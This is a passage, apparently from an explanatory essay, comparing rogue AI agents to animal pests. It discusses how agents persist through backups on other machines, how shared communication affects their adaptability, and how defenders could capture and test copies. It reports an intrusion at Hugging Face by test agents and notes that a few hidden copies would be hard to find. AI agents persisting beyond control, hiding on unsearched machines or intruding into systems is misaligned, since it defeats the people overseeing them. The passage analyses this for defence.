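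A single agent can also matter without a population. A lone rat on an island dies within a few years and leaves no offspring unless it is a pregnant female, but an agent can run for as long as its machine does, or longer if it has a backup on another machine. Agents can also do harm without a self-sustaining population. According to Lo and Zhao, about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents in an OpenAI test took part in the intrusion at Hugging Face, and OpenAI was running all of them.

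Communication could make agents either hardier or more fragile than animals. Agents that shared every discovery would adapt together, but a defender who read their messages would learn where they were and what they planned. If the agents were identical, defenders who captured one could run it thousands of times in isolation, try different countermeasures on it, and use the best one against the rest. People who poison rats can't test this precisely, because no test animal matches every rat in a city.

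The defenders would also have AI, and Boudry expects domesticated systems to hunt the feral ones. The defenders would have more computing power, could use newer models than most rogue agents, and could get help from the companies that own the machines. These advantages should make large populations of rogue agents hard to sustain. They would help less against a few copies on machines that nobody had asked the defenders to search.
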